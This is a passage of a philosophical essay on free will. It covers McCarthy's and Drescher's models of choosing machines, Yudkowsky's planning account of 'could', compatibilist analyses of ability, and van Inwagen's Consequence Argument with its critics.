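McCarthy (2005), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, divides choosing into two stages in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. An agent first works out the available actions and their consequences, then picks the action whose consequences it prefers and does it.

He expresses this in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(e, s) stands for the situation that would follow if event *e* happened in situation *s*. Many events might happen in *s*, and a theory of Result doesn't specify which one does, so it describes a branching set of futures. Occurs(e, s) adds that *e* does happen, which makes Result(e, s) the next situation. For an actor with two actions, *a1* and *a2*, McCarthy's main formulas are these (leaving out a repeated argument):

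1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)
2. Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

By the first formula, the actor does whatever he chooses. By the second, he chooses *a1* if he prefers the situation it would lead to, and otherwise *a2*. McCarthy applies them to a man he calls greedy John:

- Result(A1, S0) = S1 and Result(A2, S0) = S2
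- Wealth(John, S1) = $2 million and Wealth(John, S2) = $1 million
- For any two situations, if John is wealthier in the first, he prefers the first.

It follows that John does A1. The theory is deterministic once it includes the rule for choosing, but it still contains the branching theory of Result. S2 never happens, but the derivation needs S2 and the sum of money in it, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare using Prefers.

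McCarthy tried a more general version in which the actor ranks the actions directly, using Prefers-action(actor, a1, a2, s). The original version is the special case in which preferring an action means preferring its result. He doubted that this generality was useful, since he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. He also sketched a way to compare freedom between situations. One situation is at least as free as another if every result the actor could achieve with a single action in the second is also achievable with a single action in the first. For example, someone might drive to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to.

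Behaviour alone can't show whether a system chooses in McCarthy's sense, because that depends on its internal structure. The usual noughts-and-crosses program compares moves. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each in a table, and a program using the table would play identically without comparing anything. Ken Thompson built chess programs that used such tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. Yudkowsky's claim that a program must examine the options it rejects therefore holds for programs that choose by comparing consequences, but not for every program that behaves the same way.

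Gary Drescher, another artificial intelligence researcher, distinguished these two kinds of machine. A situation-action machine has rules that go directly from the circumstances to an action. A choice machine selects an action according to what would be the case if it took that action. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) imagined an agent in a computer-generated world where the program determines everything that happens. The agent works out that moving one way would get it some fruit and moving the other way would take it over a cliff, so it moves towards the fruit. Drescher argued that the agent really chooses despite the fixed outcome, just as a machine really adds a list of numbers whose total was already determined. McCarthy had seen Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) before publication and thought that its "choice system" corresponded pretty well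 to his own theory.

The commuter could replace her program with a situation-action rule. If rain counts as 20 units of discomfort, the rule "cycle when the chance of rain is below 50%, otherwise take a taxi" gives the same answers as the full calculation. Because the rule doesn't include the fare, it would start giving wrong answers if the fare changed. It also has no set of options to label as possible.

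People seem to work in both ways. McCarthy observed that people often practice in order to replace comparing consequences with an automatic response. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked why thinking hard about a decision feels so different from walking home on autopilot, if both are just algorithms. On this account, they feel different because only the first involves labelling a set of options. If so, the more habitual an action is, the weaker the person's sense of alternatives should be while performing it. The surveys of choosing haven't tested this prediction.

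### Why an explanation looks like a rival

The planner explains why alternatives seem open better than it explains why people worry that determinism rules them out. The "reachable" label doesn't explain why many people expect determinism to bypass their own thoughts but not a computer's data. Two other theories address this directly, and both start from a person's model of herself.

The older one comes from Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence. In *Matter, Mind and Models*, Minsky (1965) calls one thing a model of another, for a particular person, if she can use it to answer questions about the other. She answers ordinary questions about herself, such as how tall she is, from a model of herself. To answer a broad question, such as what kind of thing she is, she has to describe that model, which takes a model of the model. Minsky suggests that when she asks how her mind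 works, she recognises rules in some areas but not in others. She could attribute the rest to chance, but being subject to chance seems as humiliating as being under someone's control. So she adds a third part to her model, a will. The will has no internal structure and can't acquire any, because as soon as she notices a regularity in it, she moves that regularity to the part with rules.

Minsky also conjectures that people resist determinism because they learn in childhood to recognise and dislike compulsion. He suggests that when adults hear that laws "control" their behaviour, they take this as another case of compulsion and resent it. Schlick had blamed the same confusion between laws and coercion, and Minsky adds an account of how it arises. He gives no evidence for this account, and it predicts resentment of laws more clearly than it predicts the belief that one's thoughts would have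 no effect under determinism. More usefully, he describes the will as a part of the model that loses everything a person comes to understand, which explains why each advance in psychology can seem to leave the will with less to do.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a different mechanism in *The Active Self* (2024), part of his series on intuitive self-models. In his account, the brain's cortex learns to predict what will happen next. It soon predicts a rock in the hand almost perfectly. It can't predict the individual specks of static on a television, but they stop attracting attention. A live mouse stays surprising and keeps attracting attention. Byrnes argues that the brain treats this surprisingness as a property of the mouse, much as people treat funniness as a property of a joke. He calls this property vitalistic force. When something behaves unpredictably but reliably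 ends up with a certain result, we also say that it wants that result. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict the exact movements of his hand, but she can predict that the coffee will reach his mouth.

A person then observes much the same pattern in her own mind. An appealing idea sets off planning, she can't tell in advance what plan she will come up with, and the plan tends to bring about what appealed to her. Her brain explains this by positing something inside her that wants and decides. Byrnes calls this the Active Self, and he thinks nothing in the brain corresponds to it. Unpredictability seems to be part of the Active Self's nature, so the idea that a hidden mechanism determines her decisions seems as contradictory to her as a square circle.

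This theory explains the difference between people and computers better than the planner does. Byrnes says that when a complicated clockwork device surprises us, we blame our ignorance of its gears, so learning how it works takes nothing away from it. Most people presumably see a computer the same way. But when a complete set of causes explains a human decision, they think those causes replace the Active Self, which they had taken to be the source. The theory also fits Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran's finding that chemical descriptions of the brain trouble people more than descriptions of thoughts and plans. Byrnes says that weak causes, such as hunger making someone want food, don't threaten the intuition, but that stronger predictions do.

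He limits his claim to the self-model he considers most common in his own culture. In January 2026 he changed his term from "homunculus" to "Active Self", partly because he had underestimated how much people's ideas of themselves vary. One commenter on the original version was astonished that anybody thought of themselves this way. Another looked for the homunculus between ranking the options and acting on the best one, and usually found nothing. These are only anecdotes, but they are consistent with the apartment study, where no such self came up. The alternatives and the Active Self may therefore come from different processes, so that a person could report open options without reporting a self that picks between them.

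Treating surprise as a property of a mouse also shouldn't obviously make the mouse seem alive. Someone who knew only that brains do this might just as easily expect the mouse to seem erratic. So Byrnes's theory explains that impression less well than it explains people's resistance to hidden causes. In the last post of his series, *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes calls explaining how a deterministic brain can make decisions a great start, but argues that the Active Self still distorts how people think about laziness and willpower.

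### Do people plan this way?

Yudkowsky asserts, without citing experiments, that the brain has an instinctive planning algorithm. He doesn't claim that this algorithm works exactly like forward chaining, and he notes that people can't search through millions of options as a program can. His evidence is that such an algorithm would produce the impressions people have, but other mechanisms might produce them too.

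*Solution to the free will homework problem*, by a local group of LessWrong readers, proposes an algorithm for answering "Could X have happened?" The algorithm looks for a history that branches off from the real one, ends in X, and contradicts nothing the person knows, apart from what she knows because X didn't happen. The group adds that the part of her that thinks about herself doesn't know exactly how she makes decisions. So when asked whether she could have had a different breakfast, she finds a suitable history and says yes.

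The two proposals give different answers when a person knows what she would do. The group's example is "Could you have burned all that money instead of spending it?" A woman who knows that she would never burn money can't find a history in which she burns it that fits everything she knows about herself, so their algorithm seems to give the answer no. Yudkowsky's gives the answer yes, because burning money is an action like any other. Most people would probably say that they could have burned it but never would have, which favours reachability. The group left this case open and doubted that their algorithm closely matches how people think.

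McCarthy suggested an experiment to find out whether apes compare consequences. An ape moves a lever left or right to push a treat off a shelf. The treat bounces off six baffles and lands in front of either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set each baffle in two ways, giving 64 possible arrangements. If an ape that has practised on 32 of them gets the rest right without further trial and error, it is probably following the treat's path in its head and not just reacting to arrangements it has learned.

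People could presumably pass this test, but that would show only that they compare consequences, not that the sense of open alternatives comes from doing so. A better experiment would train people on a choice until they respond automatically, and ask them at several points during training how open the other option seems. If practice made no difference, that would seriously weaken Yudkowsky's explanation. For now, the explanation is a plausible hypothesis about people. It is better established for possible minds, since the commuter's program shows that a completely deterministic system may need to treat several actions as available.

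### Does "reachable" already mean "can"?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Joseph Knecht objected that the post breaks its own rules by using "able" to explain "could", since "reachable" means "able to be reached". Yudkowsky told him to replace "reachable" with "fizzbin". The program labels all the actions fizzbin, then gives the same label to whatever reliably follows from a fizzbin state. If the goal gets the label, the program outputs the actions that led to it. A computer can do this without any notion of ability.

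Knecht answered that the new word made no difference, because the algorithm still separates states that can be labeled from states that can't, and explaining that "can" by another search would lead to an endless regress. Another reader replied that some states simply get the label and others don't. This seems right. The regress stops at the list of actions, which for the commuter is just "bus, bicycle, taxi". The program doesn't have to check first that these are possible, and they may not be. If the taxi drivers are on strike, the program will still label the taxi reachable. Likewise, the woman in the café would feel able to order tea if the café had run out without her knowing.

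For deciding which actions belong on the list, McCarthy (2000) offers a definition of "can" that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. He treats the world as a set of connected machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can do, we replace the signals it sends with signals from outside. The machine can bring about a state if some sequence of these signals would lead to it, regardless of what the machine will actually send.

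In McCarthy's example, three machines each hold a number that starts at 0. At every step, the second machine adds to its number whatever the first sends, plus twice whatever the third sends. The first sends 2 when its own number is 0, and otherwise 1. The third sends nothing while its number is 0, which it always is. So the second machine's number goes from 0 to 2 in the first step, and since it never falls, it is never 1. If the first machine had sent 1, the second machine's number would have become 1. Nothing the third machine sent could have had that result, because the 2 from the first machine already takes the number past 1. In McCarthy's terms, the first machine can make the second hold 1 but won't, while the third can't.

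The definition gives different answers depending on where we cut the wires. If we cut them at a man's joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would take him over it. If we cut them where nerve signals reach his muscles, he can't make the jump because his muscles aren't strong enough, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, since the right signals would keep him upright. McCarthy thought several such notions were useful and that we shouldn't look for a single best one.

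So the explanation still relies on "would", though not on "can". The program has to work out what would happen if she took the taxi, on a morning when she won't. In his reply to Knecht, Yudkowsky says that the algorithm sets one part of its model to a chosen value and computes what follows. A program can carry out that definite calculation, but it is less clear what makes the result correct when the program could never have returned "taxi" with those figures. Drescher says that his own argument needs a convincing theory of this relation, which he calls "would be-if", and that his talk doesn't supply one.

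### Is a label a feeling?

The commuter's program labels the taxi reachable and presumably feels nothing. Yudkowsky says the label is how the algorithm "feels from inside", but most algorithms don't seem to feel anything. Someone could accept this whole account of the planner and still ask why a label in the brain should come with an experience.

Labeling actions as possible isn't enough to explain the feeling of free will. McCarthy distinguishes having choices from knowing that one has them, which he says needs more structure. In his later paper he writes that chess programs have choices but aren't conscious of them. He thinks people also have access to the first stage of the process, which lays out the options before selection. They can report its contents, and he holds that this report, whether spoken or only thought, *is* the sensation of free will. A system with this access would report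 that it can take either option. It wouldn't mention a deterministic rule for choosing between them unless it also had access to that rule.

This explains why people report open alternatives and believe in them, which is all the surveys measured. It can also explain why they don't describe the alternatives as labels. Byrnes points out that a person looking at a white shirt takes the whiteness to belong to the shirt and doesn't notice a belief about whiteness in her own mind. Similarly, a brain that represents tea as reachable is representing something about tea. It would need a further representation to mark the first as something the brain itself produced.

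A critic can fairly object that reporting and feeling are different things, and that McCarthy has merely declared them the same. The planning account doesn't answer this objection, but the objection applies equally to every experience. A theory of colour vision can explain why a tomato looks red and not green without explaining why seeing involves any experience at all. In the same way, the planner is meant to explain why both drinks seem open to the woman and the arrival of her train doesn't. An explanation of why brain processes come with experience would show why choosing feels like something, but it wouldn't settle whether she could have ordered the tea.

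## Choosing a meaning for "could have done otherwise"

The woman in the café has ordered coffee, and she says afterward that she could have had tea. If a planning process like the one Yudkowsky describes produced the remark, we know why she said it, but not whether it is true. If determinism is true and "could" means "could, given every earlier cause", she is wrong. But people use the word in several ways, and compatibilists have looked for a meaning that makes her remark true. Each of their proposals holds some facts about the morning fixed and lets others vary, and most of the disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed.

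### "If she had chosen to"

On the conditional analysis, "she could have done X" means "she would have done X if she had chosen to". Its best-known twentieth-century defenders were G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer. Moore observed in *Ethics* (1912) that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but could not have run two miles in five. He had done neither, so a record of his morning would not distinguish them. The conditional distinguishes them because he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would have failed to run two miles in five minutes even if he had chosen to. This difference exists whether or not determinism is true.

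The analysis also fits what most of the students in the 2004 survey by Nahmias and colleagues said they meant.

Keith Lehrer produced the standard counterexample in the 1960s. A host offers a bowl of red sweets to a guest whose pathological aversion to them makes her unable to choose to take one. Her arm works, so she would take a sweet if she chose to. The conditional is therefore true of her, even though she can't take a sweet.

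A defender might add that the guest must also have been able to *choose* the sweet. That "able" needs its own analysis. If it gets the same one, it means that she would have chosen the sweet if she had chosen to choose it, and we can then ask whether she could have chosen to choose it. Ayer had tried to exclude compulsion separately, by requiring that nobody had forced the person's choice and that the person was not like a kleptomaniac, who steals no matter what he decides. But Lehrer's guest meets both conditions, because nobody is forcing her and she would act on the decision if she could make it.

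List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adapts a more general argument from Lehrer. Take two statements about a person and an action X:

1. She does not try to do X.
2. If she does not try to do X, she cannot do X.

Together they imply that she can't do X, but not that she would fail if she tried. For example, a woman under anaesthetic isn't trying to stand up, and she can't stand up while she is in the state that stops her trying. To try, she would have to be awake, and then she would probably succeed. So "she can" and "she would if she tried" have different implications, which they wouldn't if they meant the same thing.

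### Abilities as dispositions

A lump of sugar in a dry jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Solubility is a disposition, a standing property that shows itself only in certain conditions. Several recent compatibilists think abilities are dispositions too. Michael Fara holds, roughly, that a person can do X if she is disposed to do X when she tries to in suitable circumstances. Kadri Vihvelin takes free will to be a bundle of dispositions, including the disposition to choose in response to reasons. The woman in the café had all of these dispositions while she ordered coffee, just as the sugar is soluble while dry.

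This resembles the conditional analysis, but dispositions are not simple conditionals either. Suppose a sorcerer guards a fragile glass and would harden it the instant anyone struck it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it is fragile now. Philosophers call a disposition that would vanish when tested "finkish". David Lewis dealt with such cases by asking what would happen if the object kept its relevant intrinsic properties for a short time after the test began. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) extend his analysis to people, treating abilities as dispositions to act in particular ways in particular circumstances, where the person's own skills, beliefs and desires are among the causes of the act.

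An account of this kind can answer Lehrer. The guest would choose a red sweet only if she lost her aversion, and we must now hold that aversion fixed. She therefore has no disposition to choose the sweet, however good a reason someone gives her.

But a person can keep an ability without being able to use it. According to List, Randolph Clarke summed up this case for compatibilism as the inference that, because determinism allows dispositions that never show themselves, it also allows abilities that nobody exercises. Clarke objects, in essence, that incompatibilists can accept this. They can agree that the woman kept her general ability to say "tea", which she has even when she is asleep, but doubt that she could have used it at the counter, with things as they were.

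List makes the same complaint with the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She still has the general ability to play it, but in the ordinary sense she couldn't have played better that day. Ann Whittle, another critic, calls this general ability "global" and argues that moral responsibility requires more.

The obvious repair is to describe the circumstances more narrowly, so that the pianist is disposed to play well at home but not in auditions. This gives the right answer for her, but a defender of dispositions then needs a reason to stop at some intermediate level of detail. With too little detail, she still counts as able to play. If the circumstances include the exact state of every molecule in the hall and in her brain, determinism leaves her disposed to do only what she did.

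### Holding her psychology fixed

List offers such a reason. In a podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he said that he had drunk coffee at breakfast that morning, and he wanted to say that at the moment of choice he really could have had tea. He thought it would weaken this claim to say only that he would have had tea if the world had been a little different, since many things would have been different in a different world.

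List draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued in 1977 that "can" always carries an unspoken "in view of". In view of the available transport, we can get from London to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus. In view of our budget, perhaps we can only take the bus. Kratzer described a Professor Schielrecht, a latter-day follower of the Vienna Circle, who hears that a judge is asking whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. The professor calls the question senseless because, given the whole situation, including the murderer's dispositions, the man could not have. Kratzer thought the professor had misunderstood the judge, who was asking in view of only some aspects of the situation. List argues that when we ask what a person could have done, we mean in view of her capacities as an agent, as our best psychological theories describe them, not the complete physical history of the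 world.

He calls what is possible on such a description agentially possible. To show that there can be several agential possibilities in a deterministic world, he treats the world as a system that passes through a series of states. A history *h* assigns a state to every time, and *h*ₜ is the part of that history up to time *t*. Determinism is then the claim that for any two possible histories *h* and *h′* and any time *t*,

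if *h*ₜ = *h′*ₜ, then *h* = *h′*.

In other words, if two histories match up to some moment, they also match at every later moment. Something is possible at a time if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that time.

Imagine a world with only two moments and four exact physical states, or microstates. A psychologist sees only macrostates, which record what the woman believes, wants and does.

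| Microstate at the counter | Macrostate at the counter | Next microstate | Next macrostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A (undecided, wants a hot drink) | s3 | B (orders tea) |
| s2 | A (undecided, wants a hot drink) | s4 | C (orders coffee) |

The physical histories are (s1, s3) and (s2, s4). They differ from the start and each microstate has one successor, so the physical level is deterministic. In the psychologist's terms, the histories are (A, B) and (A, C). These agree at the first moment and differ at the second, so the psychological level isn't deterministic. Given A alone, both tea and coffee are possible, even though the physical laws have no exceptions.

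The result depends on s1 and s2 sharing a macrostate. If psychologists found a difference between them, such as a slight craving for caffeine, they would split A into two macrostates with one successor each, and the woman would have no alternatives. List accepts this, and says that a deterministic psychology would refute his view. He thinks we are unlikely to get one, because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in what people do. His expectation is reasonable, but his view makes the truth of "I could have had tea" depend on how much detail the best psychology turns out to need.

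### Which microstate was she in?

Suppose the woman was in s2. The history in which she orders tea begins with s1, and she was never in s1. Several of List's critics conclude that her alternatives were not real. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agential level too. In the café, the probability of tea given A might be one half, but given A and s2 it is zero. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, restate the argument using List's diagrams. Their agent is deliberating between tea and coffee, and her psychological state is also compatible with her ending up with vodka. The world is always in one physical state, so two of the three drinks would have required a different physical past.

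As Elzein and Pernu (2017) explain in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, List's approach was supposed to give incompatibilists the ability they ask for, which is to do otherwise in one's actual circumstances, with the past and the laws held constant. Elzein and Pernu conclude that it doesn't resolve the deadlock over free will.

List answered objections of this kind by telling Carroll that openness at the level of agents isn't just ignorance of the microstate. If only the finest level of description were real, then solid surfaces, universities and unemployment would be unreal too. When our best theory of a large-scale phenomenon is indeterministic, he thinks we should accept that the phenomenon is indeterministic, just as we would in particle physics. The best theories of human action include several options for each person. List points out that adding or removing an option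 can change what such a theory predicts, even if the person never picks that option.

The comparison with unemployment shows that macrostates are real, but the critics can accept that and still ask whether the woman could have got to a cup of tea from her actual state, which includes s2. The argument from psychological theories doesn't settle this question either. An explanation of why the commuter's program selected the bicycle has to mention its score for the taxi, but that score covers only what would follow *if* she took one. An explanation can need that conditional even if only one future was open to her.

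Even so, the objection doesn't show that the agential reading of "could" is false. If Kratzer is right, the woman could have ordered tea in view of her psychological state, but couldn't have in view of the complete physical past. List was wrong only if he meant more than this. Sekatskaya and Gebharter similarly conclude that his position is consistent only as a form of classical compatibilism. By this they mean the view that free will requires alternatives, and that these include what a person does in worlds whose past or laws differ slightly from ours. They recommend that List hold only the laws and the *agential* past fixed.

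List's charge against the conditional analysis therefore applies to his own reading too, because his tea-drinkers also live in a slightly different world. The difference is just too small to show up in a psychological description. But his reading keeps everything the woman thought and wanted the same up to the moment of choice, which brings it closer to what the minority of students in the 2004 survey meant.

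It also makes her order look like luck. Alfred Mele has objected that if the same thoughts and desires can lead to either drink, the difference comes from microscopic details she doesn't control. List replies that an action can be possible for someone without being rational for her. Martin Luther could have renounced his writings, but only by betraying his values. Sekatskaya and Gebharter think this gives people one kind of control, because their reasons can explain what they do. It doesn't let them make a difference to which possible future comes about.

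The agential reading also has a problem that is easier to fix. The woman's state at the counter is compatible with her train being late and with its being on time, but whether the train is late is not up to her. List considers a remedy that David Storrs-Fox suggested to him, on which a person can do X only if X is agentially possible *and* she would succeed if she tried. He leaves the second condition out for simplicity, but it seems hard to do without, especially in cases where a physical detail prevents an action. *Compatibilist libertarianism* gives an elaborate example, the "atomic slit case". A simpler one would be a lock that opens only when a certain atom inside it is in the right state. No psychological theory mentions the atom, but it can prevent someone from opening the door. To explain why the atom limits what a person can do while the microstate of her brain does not, List would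 probably have to say that the lock would stay shut even if she tried to open it. The best version of his reading thus includes the conditional that he rejected as an analysis.

### What Yudkowsky's "could" amounts to

Yudkowsky's driver feels that she could go to San Francisco any time she wanted. This makes her ability conditional on what she wants, so of the three readings, Moore's is the closest to Yudkowsky's meaning. McCarthy's definition of "can" is even closer, since both depend on what would follow if the system acted differently.

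So Lehrer's guest is a problem for Yudkowsky too. Taking a sweet is an action, so the planner labels it reachable by default, and she may well feel that she could take one. On McCarthy's definition, whether she really can depends on where we cut the wires. If we cut them between her brain and her hand, some signals would move her hand to the bowl, so she can take a sweet. We could instead cut them further back, where information about the sweets reaches the part of her brain that decides, and vary that information. Suppose the host offers her £10,000, or tells her that the sweets contain a medicine she needs. If nothing of this sort would get her to take one, she can't. The woman in the café passes the same test, because a lower price for tea might have changed her choice.

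Varying a person's reasons seems a better way to test "could have" than varying her choice. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly proposed asking whether we could get a person to act differently by reasoning with him, threatening him or offering him incentives. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith also tie free will to responsiveness to reasons, according to List. Varying reasons also answers another reader, who complained that Yudkowsky's possibilities were empty because Mars too could be anywhere in its orbit if Mars were different. Mars would be elsewhere if its history had been different, but it has no process that compares positions, so we can't move it by giving it a reason.

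The test doesn't always give a clear answer. Perhaps the guest would take a sweet to save her child's life but not for any amount of money. We would then have to say which reasons count, and whether she could have taken one may be a matter of degree.

Yudkowsky's sense of "could" isn't new. One of the first people to comment on his post, who had just taken a university course on free will, told him that his position corresponded almost precisely to classical compatibilism, and on the meaning of "could" it does. Yudkowsky told his readers that "I could have chosen differently" uses a sense of "could" that doesn't require it to have been physically possible to choose differently. Hume could have written the same about his hypothetical liberty. The homework problem, however, had told students not to argue that free will is compatible with determinism. Yudkowsky can explain the impression without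 taking a side on that, but he has to take one to call the impression *correct*.

An incompatibilist could accept every detail of the planner and conclude that it produces a false belief. The mechanism therefore doesn't remove the need for compatibilism, but it gives compatibilists an argument that Hume and Moore didn't have. The planner uses the label "reachable" to decide which actions are worth comparing. The label misleads the planner if acting would not have the expected result, as in the taxi strike. It doesn't mislead the planner merely because earlier causes settle which action it will take, since the comparison is one of those causes. If the woman's remark about tea reports this label, then a conditional reading of the remark describes what would make the label useful to her, and doesn't rescue free will by changing the subject.

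This argument covers only the label's purpose. When she says "I could have", she may also mean that nothing before that moment had settled what she would do, and no conditional makes that true in a deterministic world. Many people seem to mean this after a lesson in determinism.

The readings also differ in how well they match judgements people already make. List notes that judges attribute a premeditated crime to the offender's free will, but not harm a sleepwalker causes by accident. We also distinguish competent adults from people who act out of compulsion. The table applies each reading to a sleepwalker who walks out of her front door, an addict who takes a drug, and the woman in the café. It includes the version of the conditional that varies a person's reasons.

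| Reading of "could have" | Could the sleepwalker have stayed in? | Could the addict have refused the drug? | Could the woman have ordered tea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would have if she had chosen to | Yes, because to choose she would have had to be awake | Yes, if choosing to refuse would have worked, even if she couldn't choose it | Yes |
| She would have if she had had different reasons | No, because a reason to stay in would not have affected her | Only if some reason would have got her to refuse | Yes |
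| She had the disposition to do it when trying | In general yes, though she couldn't use the ability while asleep | In general yes, unless addiction has destroyed her ability to choose for reasons | Yes |
| It was agentially possible | Her state may have allowed it, but not as something she chose | No, if her psychological state allowed only one action; otherwise yes | Yes, if her psychological state allowed either drink |

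## Testing that meaning against the Consequence Argument

On a conditional reading, the woman in the café could have ordered tea because she would have done so if she had chosen to, or if she had had a good enough reason. The Consequence Argument of Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian philosopher, concludes that nobody in a deterministic world is able to do anything except what they actually do. If the argument works, the truth of that conditional isn't enough to make her able to order tea. Most discussions of the argument start from van Inwagen's book *An Essay on Free Will* (1983).

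According to the Consequence Argument, if determinism is true, her order for coffee is a consequence of the laws of nature and of events long before her birth. Neither the laws nor those events are up to her, so their consequences, including her order, aren't up to her either. The same reasoning applies to everyone else and to everything they do.

### The argument in symbols

Van Inwagen also gave a formal version, which Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets out line by line. Let □p mean that p is true as a matter of logical necessity, and let p → q mean that if p is true, so is q. Van Inwagen adds a symbol of his own:

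Np = p, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p.

He gives it two rules:

- **Alpha:** from □p, infer Np.
- **Beta:** from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha looks safe, since nobody has a choice about whether 2 + 2 = 4. Beta looks nearly as safe. If nobody has a choice about a storm flooding the road, or about the fact that the bus will be late if the road floods, then surely nobody has a choice about the bus being late.

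Let P0 be a complete description of the world at some time before people existed, let L be all the laws of nature together, and let P be any truth, such as "the woman orders coffee".

1. □((P0 & L) → P), from determinism
2. □(P0 → (L → P)), from 1 by logic
3. N(P0 → (L → P)), from 2 by alpha
4. NP0, a premise
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by beta
6. NL, a premise
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by beta

Anyone who accepts determinism and still thinks the woman could have ordered tea has to reject one of the argument's rules or one of its premises, NP0 and NL.

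### The coin nobody tossed

Beta turned out to be invalid. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson noticed that alpha and beta together let us infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. Since p → (q → (p & q)) is a logical truth, alpha lets us put N in front of it. Applying beta with Np gives N(q → (p & q)), and applying it again with Nq gives N(p & q).

Suppose a man could have tossed a coin but didn't. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a tossed coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. It should follow that nobody had a choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But the man did have a choice about that, since he could have tossed it.

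*Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)* (2022) offers a possible way out. It argues that the example needs a particular interpretation of "no choice about", and that it works only for people who deny conditional excluded middle. This principle says that either the coin would have landed heads if he had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have, he could have done something that would have made "it does not land heads" false. If it would not have, it would have landed tails, and he could have done something that would have made "it does not land tails" false. Either way, he had a choice about one of the two facts that he supposedly had no choice about. Beta is valid on Robert Stalnaker's theory of counterfactuals, which includes this principle. But many people find it hard to believe that there is a fact about how a chancy coin would have landed.

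Van Inwagen accepted that beta had failed and changed the definition. He now calls a truth untouchable if nobody has ever been able to act in such a way that it might then have been false. Michael Huemer had already proposed a definition that, according to Hausmann, is equivalent:

Up means that p is true and that, for any action anyone is or was able to do, p would still be true if they did it.

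This resolves the coin case. If the man had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, so "it does not land heads" is not untouchable.

Beta is valid for U. Suppose Up and U(p → q). If somebody did any action they are able to do, p and p → q would both still be true. q follows logically from these, so it would still be true too. Since q is also true in fact, Uq. Hausmann proves this formally using a small part of David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals. He thinks that van Inwagen, who had become less sure of beta after the coin example, should be more confident in the repaired rule.

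Another repair replaces beta with a rule that David Widerker suggested in 1987: from Up and □(p → q), infer Uq. Alexander Pruss argued in 2013 that this rule is valid too. It reaches the conclusion from the past and the laws in one step, but it needs the premise that P0 and L *taken together* are untouchable. The coin example shows why someone might accept two such premises separately but reject their combination. Hausmann's proof resolves this problem by showing that, with U, the combined premise follows from the separate ones.

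None of these proofs depends on what "able" means, so beta still holds when we put the conditional reading of "able" into the definition of U. On that reading, the woman was able to order tea. If she had ordered it, P0 and L could not both have been true, because together they imply that she orders coffee. At least one of the premises UP0 and UL is therefore false. So the repaired argument can't refute the conditional reading by logic alone. Its defender also needs a reason to believe both premises on that reading.

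Finding such a reason is harder than it was with the original wording. It is obvious that nobody has a choice about the laws of nature, but much less obvious that the laws would still hold no matter what people did, among the things they are able to do. According to Hausmann, Benjamin Schnieder has complained that the argument gets much of its force from how plausible its premises are in ordinary language, and that technical definitions put this plausibility at risk. The new definition has some odd results, such as counting a barber who is shaving himself as able to falsify "2 + 2 = 5", just because he is doing something he is able to do and the sum is false. Hausmann would prefer a version in ordinary terms but doubts that anyone has found one that is also valid.

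### Lewis on breaking the laws

In "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981), Lewis rejected the premise about the laws. His reply uses his theory of counterfactuals, which says that to find out what would have happened if the woman had ordered tea, we look at the possible world most like ours in which she does. To explain how Lewis measures likeness, Beebee (2003), in *Local Miracle Compatibilism*, compares two possible worlds in which Beebee is at the pub instead of at her desk. In one, she stays at the desk until the last moment, vanishes, and reappears in the pub doorway. In the other, a few extra neurons fire five minutes earlier, she wants a beer, and she walks there. Lewis counts the second world as closer to ours because, although its history departs from the real one a few minutes sooner, it requires a far smaller violation of our laws.

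So if the woman had ordered tea, the distant past would have been the same, and a few neurons would have fired differently shortly before she spoke. Lewis calls this a miracle, but only relative to *our* laws. The world where it happens has slightly different laws, and nothing there breaks them. He then separates two claims about what she was able to do:

- **Weak:** she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken.
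- **Strong:** she was able to break a law, by doing something that would itself have been a law-breaking event or would have caused one.

Lewis holds that people have the weak ability but not the strong one. Throwing a stone faster than light would take the strong ability, but ordering tea takes only the weak one, because the miracle would have come before the order and helped to cause it. If NL denies only the strong ability, Lewis accepts it, but it doesn't follow that she couldn't have ordered tea. If NL also denies the weak ability, that conclusion follows, but Lewis thinks NL is false.

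*van Inwagen on Free Will*, by Fischer, quotes van Inwagen's own definition of being able to make a proposition false, and that definition covers the weak ability. It says that a person can make a proposition false if he can arrange the objects around him in a way that is logically inconsistent with the proposition, given the past exactly as it was. Ordering tea, given that past, is inconsistent with L, so on this definition anyone who could have ordered tea could have made L false, without doing anything that would look like breaking a law.

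Van Inwagen has replied that Lewis still credits ordinary people with the ability to perform miracles. Graham (2017) defends Lewis in *Thinking about Free Will*, a review of van Inwagen's collected essays. When we say that someone can make a thing happen, we mean that she can do something that would either cause it or *be* it. Our intuition that nobody can perform miracles is about this kind of ability, and Lewis agrees that nobody has it. Graham doubts that we have strong intuitions about the mere claim that a law would have been different if someone had acted differently.

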